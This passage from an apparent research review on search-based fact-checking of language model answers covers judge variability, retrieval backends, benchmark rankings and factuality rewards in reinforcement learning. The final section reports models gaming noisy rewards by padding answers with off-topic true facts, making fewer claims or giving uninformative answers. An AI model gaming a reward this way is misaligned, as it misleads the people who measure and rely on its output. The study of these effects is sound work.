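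Finding the evidence was easy with the small stores, so most errors had to arise after retrieval. The single search led to 78 wrong results. In 34 of them, the final label was "not enough information" although the benchmark labelled the claim supported or refuted. The packet contained the complete annotated evidence for 33 of these 34 claims. The judge returned "not enough information" for 15 of the 33. For the other 18, it returned a different verdict, which a validation rule changed to "not enough information".

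There were four rules, and a verdict that failed any of them became "not enough information":

- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
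- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge found a sentence saying that the holiday honors them, and its reasoning correctly identified the claim as false, but its verdict was "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the label to "not enough information". A rule that took the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have prevented this error, but a better search would not have.

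The check on reporting words did the most harm. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which matched the benchmark. In one case it reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program misclassified "states" as a reporting verb. In total, the rules changed 24 verdicts, turning 10 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. They reduced correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65 and made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

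Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, describe a simpler rule that changed a claim's label to "not enough information" whenever four models gave that label an average probability of at least 0.23. The rule raised the average F1 score across the three labels from 49.3 to 54.2 but cut accuracy from 72.1% to 69.0%. With a threshold like this, a small change in probability can also change the verdict. If one extra snippet raised the average from 0.22 to 0.24, the label would change to "not enough information".

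### Ten judges on the same packets

Before the experiments described above, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence packets for the 293 claims. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, from 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC. Changing only the judge could therefore change accuracy by up to 24 points.

The judges differed most in how often they returned "not enough information". Of the 215 claims that the benchmarks labelled supported or refuted, individual judges gave this verdict to between 17 and 82. Larger models didn't give it less often. Among three Qwen models, the smallest gave it to 17 of these claims, the middle one to 37 and the largest to 28.

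Some claims were hard for most judges. At least seven of the ten left each of 26 claims undecided, while none left any of another 76 undecided. This test used an earlier version of the judge's instructions. Pavlíček and colleagues also didn't check whether the packets held complete evidence, so some of the undecided verdicts may have been reasonable.

### From small stores to full collections

For the main test of retrieval, Pavlíček and colleagues kept the claims, the 9-billion-parameter judge and the limits on evidence the same, but replaced the small stores with full collections. For the Wikipedia claims, the number of passages rose from about 50 per dataset to 20.8 million. For AVeriTeC, 282 question-and-answer pairs written by annotators gave way to 55 million passages from archived web pages. The table shows accuracy in percent:

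| Dataset | Small stores, single search | Full, single search | Full, gate | Full, ledger | Full, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 42.0 |

With a single search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. No search procedure recovered the loss, including an agent that chose its own searches and needed 8 to 11 model calls per claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search, it scored 66.0% on FEVER and 51.6% on FEVER 2.0, exactly the same as the agent, despite the agent's apparent 4-point gain on FEVER and 5-point loss on FEVER 2.0 against the earlier run. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than the single search, well within the margin of error. The gate did gain between 1 and 4 points in the run with one loaded copy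 of the model.

The cause of the fall in accuracy varied. Among the 128 Wikipedia claims with annotated evidence, the single search led to 101 correct verdicts in both conditions. The whole loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts dropped from 49 to 14. The small stores held nothing about the subjects of most of these claims. The full Wikipedia had pages about them, and the judge usually labelled the claim supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether those verdicts were justified, so some of the benchmark labels may be wrong.

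On AVeriTeC, retrieval was a clearer problem. All the pages the annotators cited were available for only 39 of 99 claims, and all of them reached the judge for only 6. The judge also worked from raw page text instead of the annotators' answers, which probably made its task harder.

### An experiment that separates the causes

A researcher who wants to know why verdicts change should extract the claims once, then search for each one with every combination of backend and date. If the checker sends one query per claim, testing another retrieval depth needs no new search, because the first three of ten saved results are the evidence packet for k = 3. With 500 claims, two backends, two dates and two depths, this takes 2,000 searches and produces 4,000 packets. Judging each packet three times takes 12,000 calls to the judge.

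Checkers that let a model plan the search need more repeats. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model can change its queries or stopping point between runs. Each retrieval depth then needs its own searches. Even with fixed queries, some searches are worth repeating on the same backend within minutes, because live results vary.

The judge should read the packets from all backends and dates in one session and in random order. If it read the September packets in September and the October packets in October, a change in the judge would look like an effect of the search date. The judge can change without any announcement. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, yet one or two labels changed between the days.

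Researchers should also save the judge's verdict before any rules change it. EverydayBench repeatedly graded the same evidence and measured the judge's effect on average scores, but it didn't separate the causes of individual verdict changes.

Saving every packet can show that a verdict changed even though the retrieved evidence did not. Suzuki ran the same 776 device assessments on two types of graphics processor. The change of hardware altered the retrieved passages for 126 assessments and the final label for 34. Of those 34 changed labels, 30 came from the 650 assessments where the judge's prompt was identical. Labels therefore changed in 4.6% of assessments with identical prompts, compared with 3.2% (4 of 126) with different ones.

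### Dividing up the variation

Let p(c, e) be the probability that the judge supports claim c when it reads the packet from retrieval condition e, such as a particular backend on a particular date. Let p̄ be the average over all claims and conditions. The total variance of the supported or not supported verdicts is p̄(1 − p̄), and in a balanced experiment it splits exactly into four parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = V_claim + V_retrieval + V_interaction + V_judge

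V_claim measures how much average support varies between claims, and V_retrieval measures how much it varies between retrieval conditions. V_interaction is the variation in p(c, e) that these two averages don't explain, as when one backend works better for some claims and worse for others. V_judge is the average of p(1 − p) over all packets, which measures the variation between repeated runs of the same judge on the same packet. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split to separate the effect of a judge's instructions from random variation between calls.

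Suppose a judge reads packets from two backends for ten claims, with these probabilities of support:

| Claims | Backend A | Backend B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 claims | 1 | 1 |
| 1 claim | 1 | 0 |
| 1 claim | 0 | 1 |
| 1 claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 claim | 0 | 0 |

Each backend leads to support for 75% of the claims on average, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It splits into:

- V_claim = 0.1125
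- V_retrieval = 0
- V_interaction = 0.05
- V_judge = 0.025

V_retrieval is zero because neither backend is more favorable on average. The choice of backend still changes the verdict on two claims, and V_interaction includes this effect. Reporting only the average effect of each backend would leave it out.

If each packet were judged only once, the verdicts on the claim with probabilities of 0.5 would differ between A and B half the time, and the backend would wrongly appear to be the cause. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that, in general, a design with one run per cell can't separate the interaction from random noise.

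If a researcher estimates each probability from R judgments and puts the estimates straight into the formulas, random variation inflates the combined retrieval and interaction terms. With two backends, the expected excess is V_judge / (2R). In the example, using four judgments per packet instead of one reduces the excess from 0.0125 to about 0.003 but doesn't remove it.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error by giving a judge identical prompts under different names, so the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two calls per prompt, the usual calculation gave an effect of 0.041. After they corrected for random variation between calls, the estimate was −0.005. Fact-checking researchers could run the same test by entering one set of packets twice, labeled as two backends.

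When two causes interact, there may also be no single way to divide a gain between them. Chen and Li studied a score that gives credit only when both the verdict and the submitted evidence are right. Switching to a new evidence source raised this score by 9.61 points but verdict accuracy by only 1.96. Replacing only the submitted evidence raised the score by 7.92 points with the old verdicts and by 9.08 with the new ones. Both figures correctly measure the effect of replacing the evidence, so a paper should report both.

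### Which statistics to use

The most useful comparison is between the flip rate across backends and the judge's flip rate on repeated packets. If each judgment is independent, the two are related by:

F_AB = F_repeat + D

F_AB is the probability that a verdict from one backend differs from a verdict from the other, and F_repeat is the probability that two judgments of the same packet differ, averaged over both backends. D is the average squared difference between the two backends' probabilities of support. In the example, F_AB is 25% and F_repeat is 5%, so the difference in evidence accounts for the other 20 points. The repeats should cover the same period and servers as the main comparison, because back-to-back calls may understate the judge's variation.

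Cohen's kappa between backends also needs to be compared with kappa between repeated judgments of the same evidence. In the example, these values are 0.33 and 0.87. If the second were no higher than the first, the judge's inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement between backends.

McNemar's test instead checks whether more verdicts change in one direction than in the other. It ignores claims whose verdict stays the same and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions, keeping 39 records only the first time and 55 only the second. The test gives a probability of about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a shift, even though 94 decisions changed.

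A high probability doesn't show that the backends give equivalent verdicts. If 10 verdicts flip each way, the test detects no shift, even if those 20 claims are the whole set. The test also has little power when flips are rare. The gate's gain with one loaded model came from 7 corrected verdicts and 1 new error, which gives a probability of 0.07.

Claims from one answer often rest on the same pages, so a confidence interval shouldn't treat them as independent. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that samples answers with replacement and keeps each answer's claims and verdicts together. Pavlíček and colleagues did something similar with groups of related claims, because their 100 FEVER claims came from only 43 groups.

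The correction can be large. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between their flips, the variance of the flip rate is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the claims were independent. For 100 answers with 23 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.2, so the 2,300 claims carry about as much information as 720 independent ones. McNemar's test also assumes independent claims, so when each answer supplies many claims, a bootstrap interval for the net change is safer.

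## Benchmark scores, rankings and reproducibility

A benchmark averages results over many answers and reports a score and a ranking, so readers rarely see individual verdicts flip. Some flips change the score and ranking far more than others.

### From flips to scores

As the comparison of two backends showed, flips in opposite directions cancel in a score, while flips in one direction add up. If G of N claims gain support between two checks and L lose it, the change in precision is:

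(G − L) / N

Benchmarks often calculate precision for each answer and then average the results, so a changed verdict counts more in a short answer. Losing support for one claim lowers the precision of an answer with 5 claims by 20 percentage points, but that of an answer with 50 by only 2.

### Sampling error and shared error

Testing more prompts reduces sampling error but not a steady bias. If the precision of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average over n prompts is 25/√n, or 2.5 points for 100 prompts and 0.25 points for 10,000.

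If the search backend misses some evidence and so lowers every average by 5 points, the typical total error is √(5² + 2.5²) = 5.6 points with 100 prompts and still 5.0 points with 10,000. The 95% confidence interval shrinks from ±4.9 to ±0.5 points, but it is centered on a value that is 5 points too low.

A shared error of this kind can leave the ranking intact. Let t be the share of a model's claims that are true, h the share of true claims that the checker supports, and f the share of false claims that it supports. The measured precision is:

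P = h × t + f × (1 − t)

If a fact-checker marks a share h of true claims and a share f of false claims as supported, and both shares are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is (h − f) times the true gap. For example, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, models with 70% and 65% true claims score 59.0% and 55.5%. The better model still leads, but by 3.5 points instead of 5, and the benchmark would need about twice as many prompts to detect the smaller gap.

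The ranking can reverse if the checker misses more of the better model's true claims. If that model writes about lesser-known facts and its h is only 0.7, it scores 52.0% and falls behind. Testing more prompts would then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Goyal and colleagues ran two automatic verifiers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers and got very different rates of unsupported claims, but a fairly stable ranking of subjects. One verifier found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other for 11.0%, and they disagreed on 22.4%. Finance had the highest unsupported rate with both, at 37.5% and 13.5%. The search was the same for both verifiers, but a search backend that missed evidence evenly across subjects would similarly raise the unsupported rate while leaving the ranking fairly stable.

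A change of search can also reorder models. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had AI agents answer 830 hard questions by searching a stored collection of documents. They ran each agent with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches them by meaning. The table shows the share of correct answers for all but the two weakest agents:

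| Agent | Word matching | Matching by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Every agent did better when the search matched by meaning instead of by words, and the top three kept their order. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from fourth place to last. It led Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with word matching and trailed it by 8.1 points with matching by meaning. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro also searched the least of these agents, six or seven times per question, so it may have had fewer chances to benefit from the better search.

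### Five training methods and two sources of evidence

Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence can reorder factuality scores too. They trained one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five published methods for making models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train on examples of better and worse answers collected in advance, while KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning.

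Each trained model then answered 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual prompts, and VeriScore checked the claims in the answers against web search results. None of the methods significantly improved precision or F1@K over the untrained model on either set.

Amatya and colleagues then checked the biography claims again with the same judge, this time against the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. A word-matching search picked passages of 25 words from the article. The last column shows the share of claims whose verdict changed:

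| Model | Claims per biography | Precision with web search | Verdicts changed with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 27.1% |
| FLAME | 23.6 | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.4% | 26.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 24.8% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.5% | 15.9% |

For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by about 20 points. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

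Nearly all the flips were claims that lost support when Wikipedia replaced web search. The untrained model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography. That drop and the 27.1% flip rate imply that about 7.0 claims per biography lost support and 0.5 gained it. Across all the models, Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

The ranking also changed with the search source. With web search, FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. KnowRL remained significantly below the untrained model. FAITH stayed first, but only because it answered with one very short sentence. A study that used only Wikipedia would therefore have reported that FactGRPO makes biographies more precise, an improvement it would not have found with web search alone.

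Off-topic claims may explain part of the reordering. A biography of a garden designer might include general remarks about what garden designers do. Many web pages support such remarks, but the designer's own article probably doesn't. When Amatya and colleagues kept the web evidence but gave credit only for relevant claims, FLAME and FactGRPO also moved ahead of the untrained model, scoring 29.4% and 30.1% against its 28.3%.

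But off-topic claims can't explain most of the drop in precision. For the untrained model, the relevance filter removed only 1.4 supported claims per biography, while 7.0 lost support when Wikipedia replaced the web. Most of the lost claims were on topic, so either the article didn't include them or the search missed the right passage.

### What the human audit measured

The 35.1% with web search is probably too low, because in the human audit mentioned earlier, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. These figures cover only claims on which the two annotators, both members of the research team, agreed. The annotators labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts and agreed on 78% of those they both labelled.

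The annotators used only the search results they were given, not their own knowledge or further searches. A rejection therefore counted as wrong only if those results supported the claim. The 35% error rate among rejections reflects how VeriScore's judge read the evidence, and it doesn't count as errors the true claims rejected because the search never found their evidence.

These errors could change scores substantially. VeriScore marked 12.0 of the untrained model's 27.6 claims per biography as supported, or 43%. If the audit's rates applied to all those claims, about 62% would have had support in the search results. This estimate is rough because the audit mixed biographies with other prompts and the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

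The audit's annotators also agreed with 76% of the acceptances based on Wikipedia evidence and 78% of the rejections. Using Wikipedia led to fewer accepted claims, and a larger share of those acceptances were wrong.

### Scores that change without a flip

Some scoring choices can change a result even when every verdict stays the same. Amatya and colleagues recalculated F1@K for the same responses using different values of K, the target number of claims. The untrained model's score on biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29.

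Because VeriScore's K is a median over the models compared, adding a model can change every other model's score. Amatya and colleagues fixed K at 20 for biographies. Adding one more set of FactGRPO's answers to the pool would have raised K to 23 and eliminated FactGRPO's only significant gain over the untrained model, which was 0.017 in F1@K after the relevance filter.

FAITH's precision also depended on how answers without any claims were scored. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, which left FAITH with 10.1% on the prompts other than biographies. Leaving them out raised its precision to 78.1%.

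Amatya and colleagues also show why a comparison should score both models in the same session. In separate runs, they first measured a gain of 2.7 points in F1@100 for FactAlign's published model over its base model. But when they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the two results differed by 1.5 points (95% interval −2.1 to 5.0), so the gain could have been noise.

They then scored both models together on 190 prompts, with the same judge and the same state of the search system. The gain was again 2.7 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 4.2. When they replaced web search with a Wikipedia index from December 2021, the gain was 3.1 points, so some differences between models persist when the source changes. Both models made about 45 claims per answer, so answer length alone gave neither much of an advantage.

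### One search service for every model

The simplest way to keep retrieval consistent across models is to give them all the same search service, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* does with Brave. This method costs little, needs no stored data and searches the current web.

However, the same search service can return different results over time. A model added to the leaderboard a year after the others searches a web that has changed since they were tested. The benchmark's human raters excluded questions whose answers they expected to change within five years. This keeps the reference answers valid for longer, but Brave can still change its index or ranking.

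Rankings are least reliable when scores are close. In the published results, Grok 4 answered 75.3% of the search questions correctly and o3 answered 74.8%. Using another search service, or the same one a few months later, could easily reverse their order.

### Stored search results

Researchers can instead save what the search service returns. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures how dangerous models' answers to hazardous science questions are, partly by checking whether the technical claims in an answer are already easy to find online. Its program sends up to three queries per claim to Google through Serper and reads the top five snippets for each query.

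The program saves each full Serper response under a key made from the query, the search settings and the date filter, which excludes pages dated after 15 April 2026. A later run looks up the key and contacts Serper only if the key is missing. Li and colleagues published the saved responses, so other researchers can repeat the evaluation without paying for searches.

This works best for answers the benchmark has already scored. A new model makes new claims, which lead to new queries that the program sends to the live web, so the new model's evidence comes from a later date than the older models' evidence. The date filter reduces this difference, but pages with old dates can contain newer text. Even an old answer can trigger a live search if the model that writes the queries words one differently.

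Identical evidence does not guarantee identical scores, contrary to what Li and colleagues write, because the judge's verdicts can still vary. To repeat the published scores exactly, a researcher would need the judge's saved outputs as well as the evidence. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a later cutoff date publish their own saved responses, which would at least let others check the same evidence.

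### Frozen corpora

A frozen corpus can answer new queries without going back to the live web, so every model searches the same documents. Its main weakness is coverage. Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions that had answers but no sources. They used o3 to find web pages supporting each answer, which failed for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages o3 cited. Human annotators then checked the evidence for the remaining 1,005 questions and approved 830.

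The project took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours and still lost a third of the questions. Questions with obscure or inaccessible evidence were more likely to drop out. The selection may also favor o3, which found the evidence and was later one of the models tested.

Chen and colleagues could assess the search separately from the model's use of the documents it returned. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the supporting documents, but only 35.4% when it had to find them with the better of the two main search methods.

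The size of the corpus matters too. The original collection has 100,195 documents, many of them chosen to distract the agents. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million, nearly 100 times as many, and tested two of the weaker agents again:

| Agent and search method | Original corpus | Enlarged corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, word matching | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, matching by meaning | 10.4% | 7.1% |
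| Search-R1, word matching | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Search-R1, matching by meaning | 10.4% | 8.3% |

They conclude that the larger corpus doesn't change the ranking of search methods or agents. Matching by meaning did stay ahead, but its lead for Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. With word matching, the two agents swapped places, although the gaps were only 3 and 6 questions out of 830.

A small collection can also make "not enough information" too easy a verdict, as it did for many of the Wikipedia claims in the small stores that Pavlíček and colleagues used.

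*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers two much larger collections, one of about 87 million English pages from a 2022 crawl of popular websites and one of more than 180 million pages from a December 2024 crawl. The service also returns the saved text of any page in these collections, so a judge can check a citation against the version the system read, even if the live page has changed.

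The study compared five research systems on 1,000 questions, first with each system's usual commercial search and then with the 2022 collection. One measure was the share of important points that each report covered. The best system, GPT-Researcher, scored 60.6% with commercial search and 64.7% with the collection. OpenDeepSearch was almost tied with Hugging Face's system with commercial search, at 32.9% to 33.0%, but moved ahead of it with the collection, at 42.8% to 35.2%. The ranking was otherwise unchanged.

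The important points came from pages that search users had clicked on, and those pages belong to the same 2022 crawl. This may help explain why the frozen collection did so well. Results for individual questions were less stable than the averages. Scores for whether citations supported a report's claims correlated least between the two searches.

### Age, licences and repeated errors

Frozen evidence becomes less suitable as models learn newer facts. With a collection from 2022, VeriScore would label a true claim about a 2026 event "unsupported". If 4% of a new model's claims concerned events after the crawl, its precision could fall by up to 4 points compared with an older model that never mentioned them. A benchmark can reduce this error by asking only about earlier events, but then it can't test whether a model is up to date.

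Licences can limit who can repeat a test. Researchers can use the 2024 collection in DeepResearchGym immediately, but must sign a research-only agreement to use the 2022 one. Copyright or the search service's terms may also restrict the publication of stored search results, because they contain text from other people's websites.

If a frozen collection of evidence lacks the page that would support a true claim, a judge that relies on that collection will miss the support in every run. The claim's flip rate may then be zero, which looks like reliability. On the live web, a second search might find the missing page and reveal the mistake. Before freezing the evidence, researchers should check a sample of rejected claims by hand, with further searches, to estimate how many true claims the collection fails to support.

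### The case for live search

Some researchers may not want to freeze the evidence at all. In real use, a search-based fact-checker has to handle the live web's missing pages, outdated snippets and conflicting sources. A frozen corpus with clean text and no failed requests could make a fragile system look as good as a robust one.

This is a good argument for testing products on the live web. Chen and colleagues accept that live tests can compare complete systems at a given time, but object that they don't separate the effect of the language model from that of the search. The live web is the right test for a developer who wants to know whether a fact-checker works for its users this month. But to show that one training method makes models more factual than another, a paper should keep the evidence fixed, because different search results could otherwise produce the difference in scores.

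Live comparisons can still be informative when researchers test all systems at about the same time, as the stable ranking of agents in EverydayBench suggests.

Even when the evidence is fixed, a ranking can depend on the rest of the set-up. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks for AI agents to common software, with a choice of live or stored web content. On simulated customer service tasks for a retailer, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original software but lost by 28.7% to 55.7% in the new software. Zhu and colleagues attribute such reversals to the software that runs the agents, including its instructions and the format for using tools, and argue that a score describes the whole configuration, not the model alone.

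For most factuality benchmarks, it makes sense to search the live web once for all models, save the results and use them for every later comparison. Researchers can then repeat the main comparison with a second source, as Amatya and colleagues did. If the ranking changes, the paper should give both rankings rather than choosing one as the result.

### What to record

The repository that Amatya and colleagues published is a useful model. It lists software and model versions, random seeds, scoring settings and the dates of calls to commercial services, and it marks values that nobody recorded. But a date alone can't bring back the search results from that day. For others to repeat a set of verdicts, a report or its data files need to include:

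- the original answers and the exact list of claims, with the version and instructions of the model that extracted them
- the search service and the route to it, such as Google through Serper, or the exact version of a frozen corpus and its search software
- every query, with the country, language, date filter, number of results and any other settings sent with it
- the time of each search, and whether it failed, was repeated or returned nothing
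- the full list of results in their original order, including titles, links, snippets and dates
- the saved text of every page the checker opened, and a note of those it couldn't open
- the rules for selecting and shortening text, and the final evidence packet for each claim
- the judge's version, instructions, temperature and other settings, and the service or hardware that ran it
- the judge's original output for each claim, any rules that changed it, and the final label
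- verdicts from repeated runs on the same packets
- the scoring formula, the value of K, the treatment of answers without claims, and any prompts left out
- the number of claims that gained and lost support in each comparison, as well as the change in the average score

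## Verdicts as training rewards

A wrong verdict used in training changes the model, whereas one in a benchmark misleads people who read the score. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a number called a reward, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. If a search-based checker supplies the reward and misses a page that supports a true statement, training can teach the model to leave that statement out.

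The two factuality rewards described below both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. In its usual form, it gives answer i this advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

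### A reward for supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore's verdicts into a reward. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. For an answer with T claims, of which VeriScore supports F, the reward is:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The first term is close to factual precision, but the extra 1 in its denominator favors longer answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, earns 0.5, while an answer with 50 claims, all supported, earns 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

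The training program gets its evidence from live Google searches, sending the claims through Serper as the model writes its answers. Running the steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The model writes four answers per prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without division by the standard deviation.

Missed pages can change the reward more than the other terms do. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and the search misses the supporting pages for 3 of those 15. The first term then drops from 0.71 to 0.57. That loss is larger than the 0.1 an answer can gain from W in the main version, which sets μ to 0.1 and λ to 0.

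The table shows what different versions of the reward did to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
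| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Without the relevance term, the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law.

The final evaluation used different models as judges but again took its evidence from Google, so it can't show whether the model became more accurate or partly learned which statements Google's snippets tend to support. Amatya and colleagues found no significant gain in precision from this method, but they used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so their result doesn't refute the original one.

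### A reward for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an all-or-nothing reward instead:

r = 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise

Before training, they searched Google with a reference answer for each prompt and saved up to ten pages as evidence, dropping prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a word-matching search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the saved pages. The judge compares the model's whole answer with these passages in one step, without extracting claims.

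Missing evidence has opposite effects under the two rewards. With VeriScore, a true claim without retrieved support lowers the reward just as a false one does. With the all-or-nothing reward, a false claim passes if none of the eight passages contradicts it. Answering "I don't know" also earns the full reward.

Training Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing reward cut the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and training with a VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. The VeriScore reward also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 53.9. The VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently had no relevance term, so the result doesn't show that the all-or-nothing reward works better than the full formula above.

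The model improved mostly by making fewer claims. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). If the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, training instead produced very short, uninformative answers that were unlikely to contradict anything.

### When the worse answer scores higher

Reward noise matters most when two answers are close in quality. Suppose each of two answers makes 20 claims, 16 of them true in one and 17 in the other. The checker supports a true claim with probability 0.90 and a false one with probability 0.05. The expected precision is:

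- 16 true claims: (16 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.73
- 17 true claims: (17 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.05) / 20 = 0.7725

If errors on different claims are independent, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.064, larger than the 0.0425 gap between the two scores. The worse answer scores higher 22% of the time and ties 20%. With ties split evenly, it wins about a third of comparisons. Using F / (T + 1) does not change these rates, because both answers have the same number of claims.

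Errors do much less harm if both answers share them. Suppose the answers are identical except for one claim, which is true in the better answer and false in the worse, and the checker always gives identical claims the same verdict. Only the differing claim can then separate the scores:

| Errors | Worse answer scores higher | Tie | Better answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for every claim | 22% | 20% | 58% |
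| Same verdict on the 19 shared claims | 0.5% | 14% | 85.5% |

A live search can give the same claim different evidence in two answers, which moves training toward the first row.

A persistent error on a claim that only one answer contains can be worse than either case. If the search backend never finds support for one of the better answer's 17 true claims, that answer's expected precision drops to 0.7275, slightly below the worse answer's 0.73. Sampling more answers would average out the random errors but not this persistent one, so the model would learn to leave out true facts that the backend can't confirm.

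### Error rates of a binary reward

For a reward of 0 or 1, let a be the false positive rate, the probability that a bad answer gets 1, and b the false negative rate, the probability that a good answer gets 0. A good answer then has an expected reward of 1 − b and a bad one has an expected reward of a. The expected difference between them is:

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a correct checker, the difference is 1. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it is 0.7. If the two rates add up to 1, the reward carries no information, and if they add up to more than 1, it favors bad answers. The gap between two precision scores shrinks by the same factor, as it does with benchmark scores. In the example with 20 claims, the factor is 0.85, so a true gap of 0.05 becomes 0.0425.

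With an all-or-nothing reward, small errors on individual claims add up over an answer. Suppose the judge wrongly sees a contradiction in 1% of true claims and misses 40% of false ones, with errors independent across claims. An answer with 20 true claims loses its reward 18% of the time. An answer with 19 true claims and one false one still earns the reward 33% of the time, so their expected rewards differ by 0.49. If the second answer has three false claims, it earns the reward only 5% of the time, and the gap grows to 0.76. The false positive rate, meaning the share of bad answers that earn the reward, depends on how many mistakes those answers contain. It tends to rise as the model improves and its remaining bad answers have fewer mistakes.

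### What comparison within a group does to noise

When noise is independent across rewards, subtracting the mean of a group of G rewards leaves 1 − 1/G of the noise variance, or 75% for groups of four. The noise averages out over many prompts, but training needs more prompts to achieve the same improvement.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect of one checker error. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are good, but the checker wrongly rejects one. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. If the checker had accepted all eight, each would have an advantage of zero.

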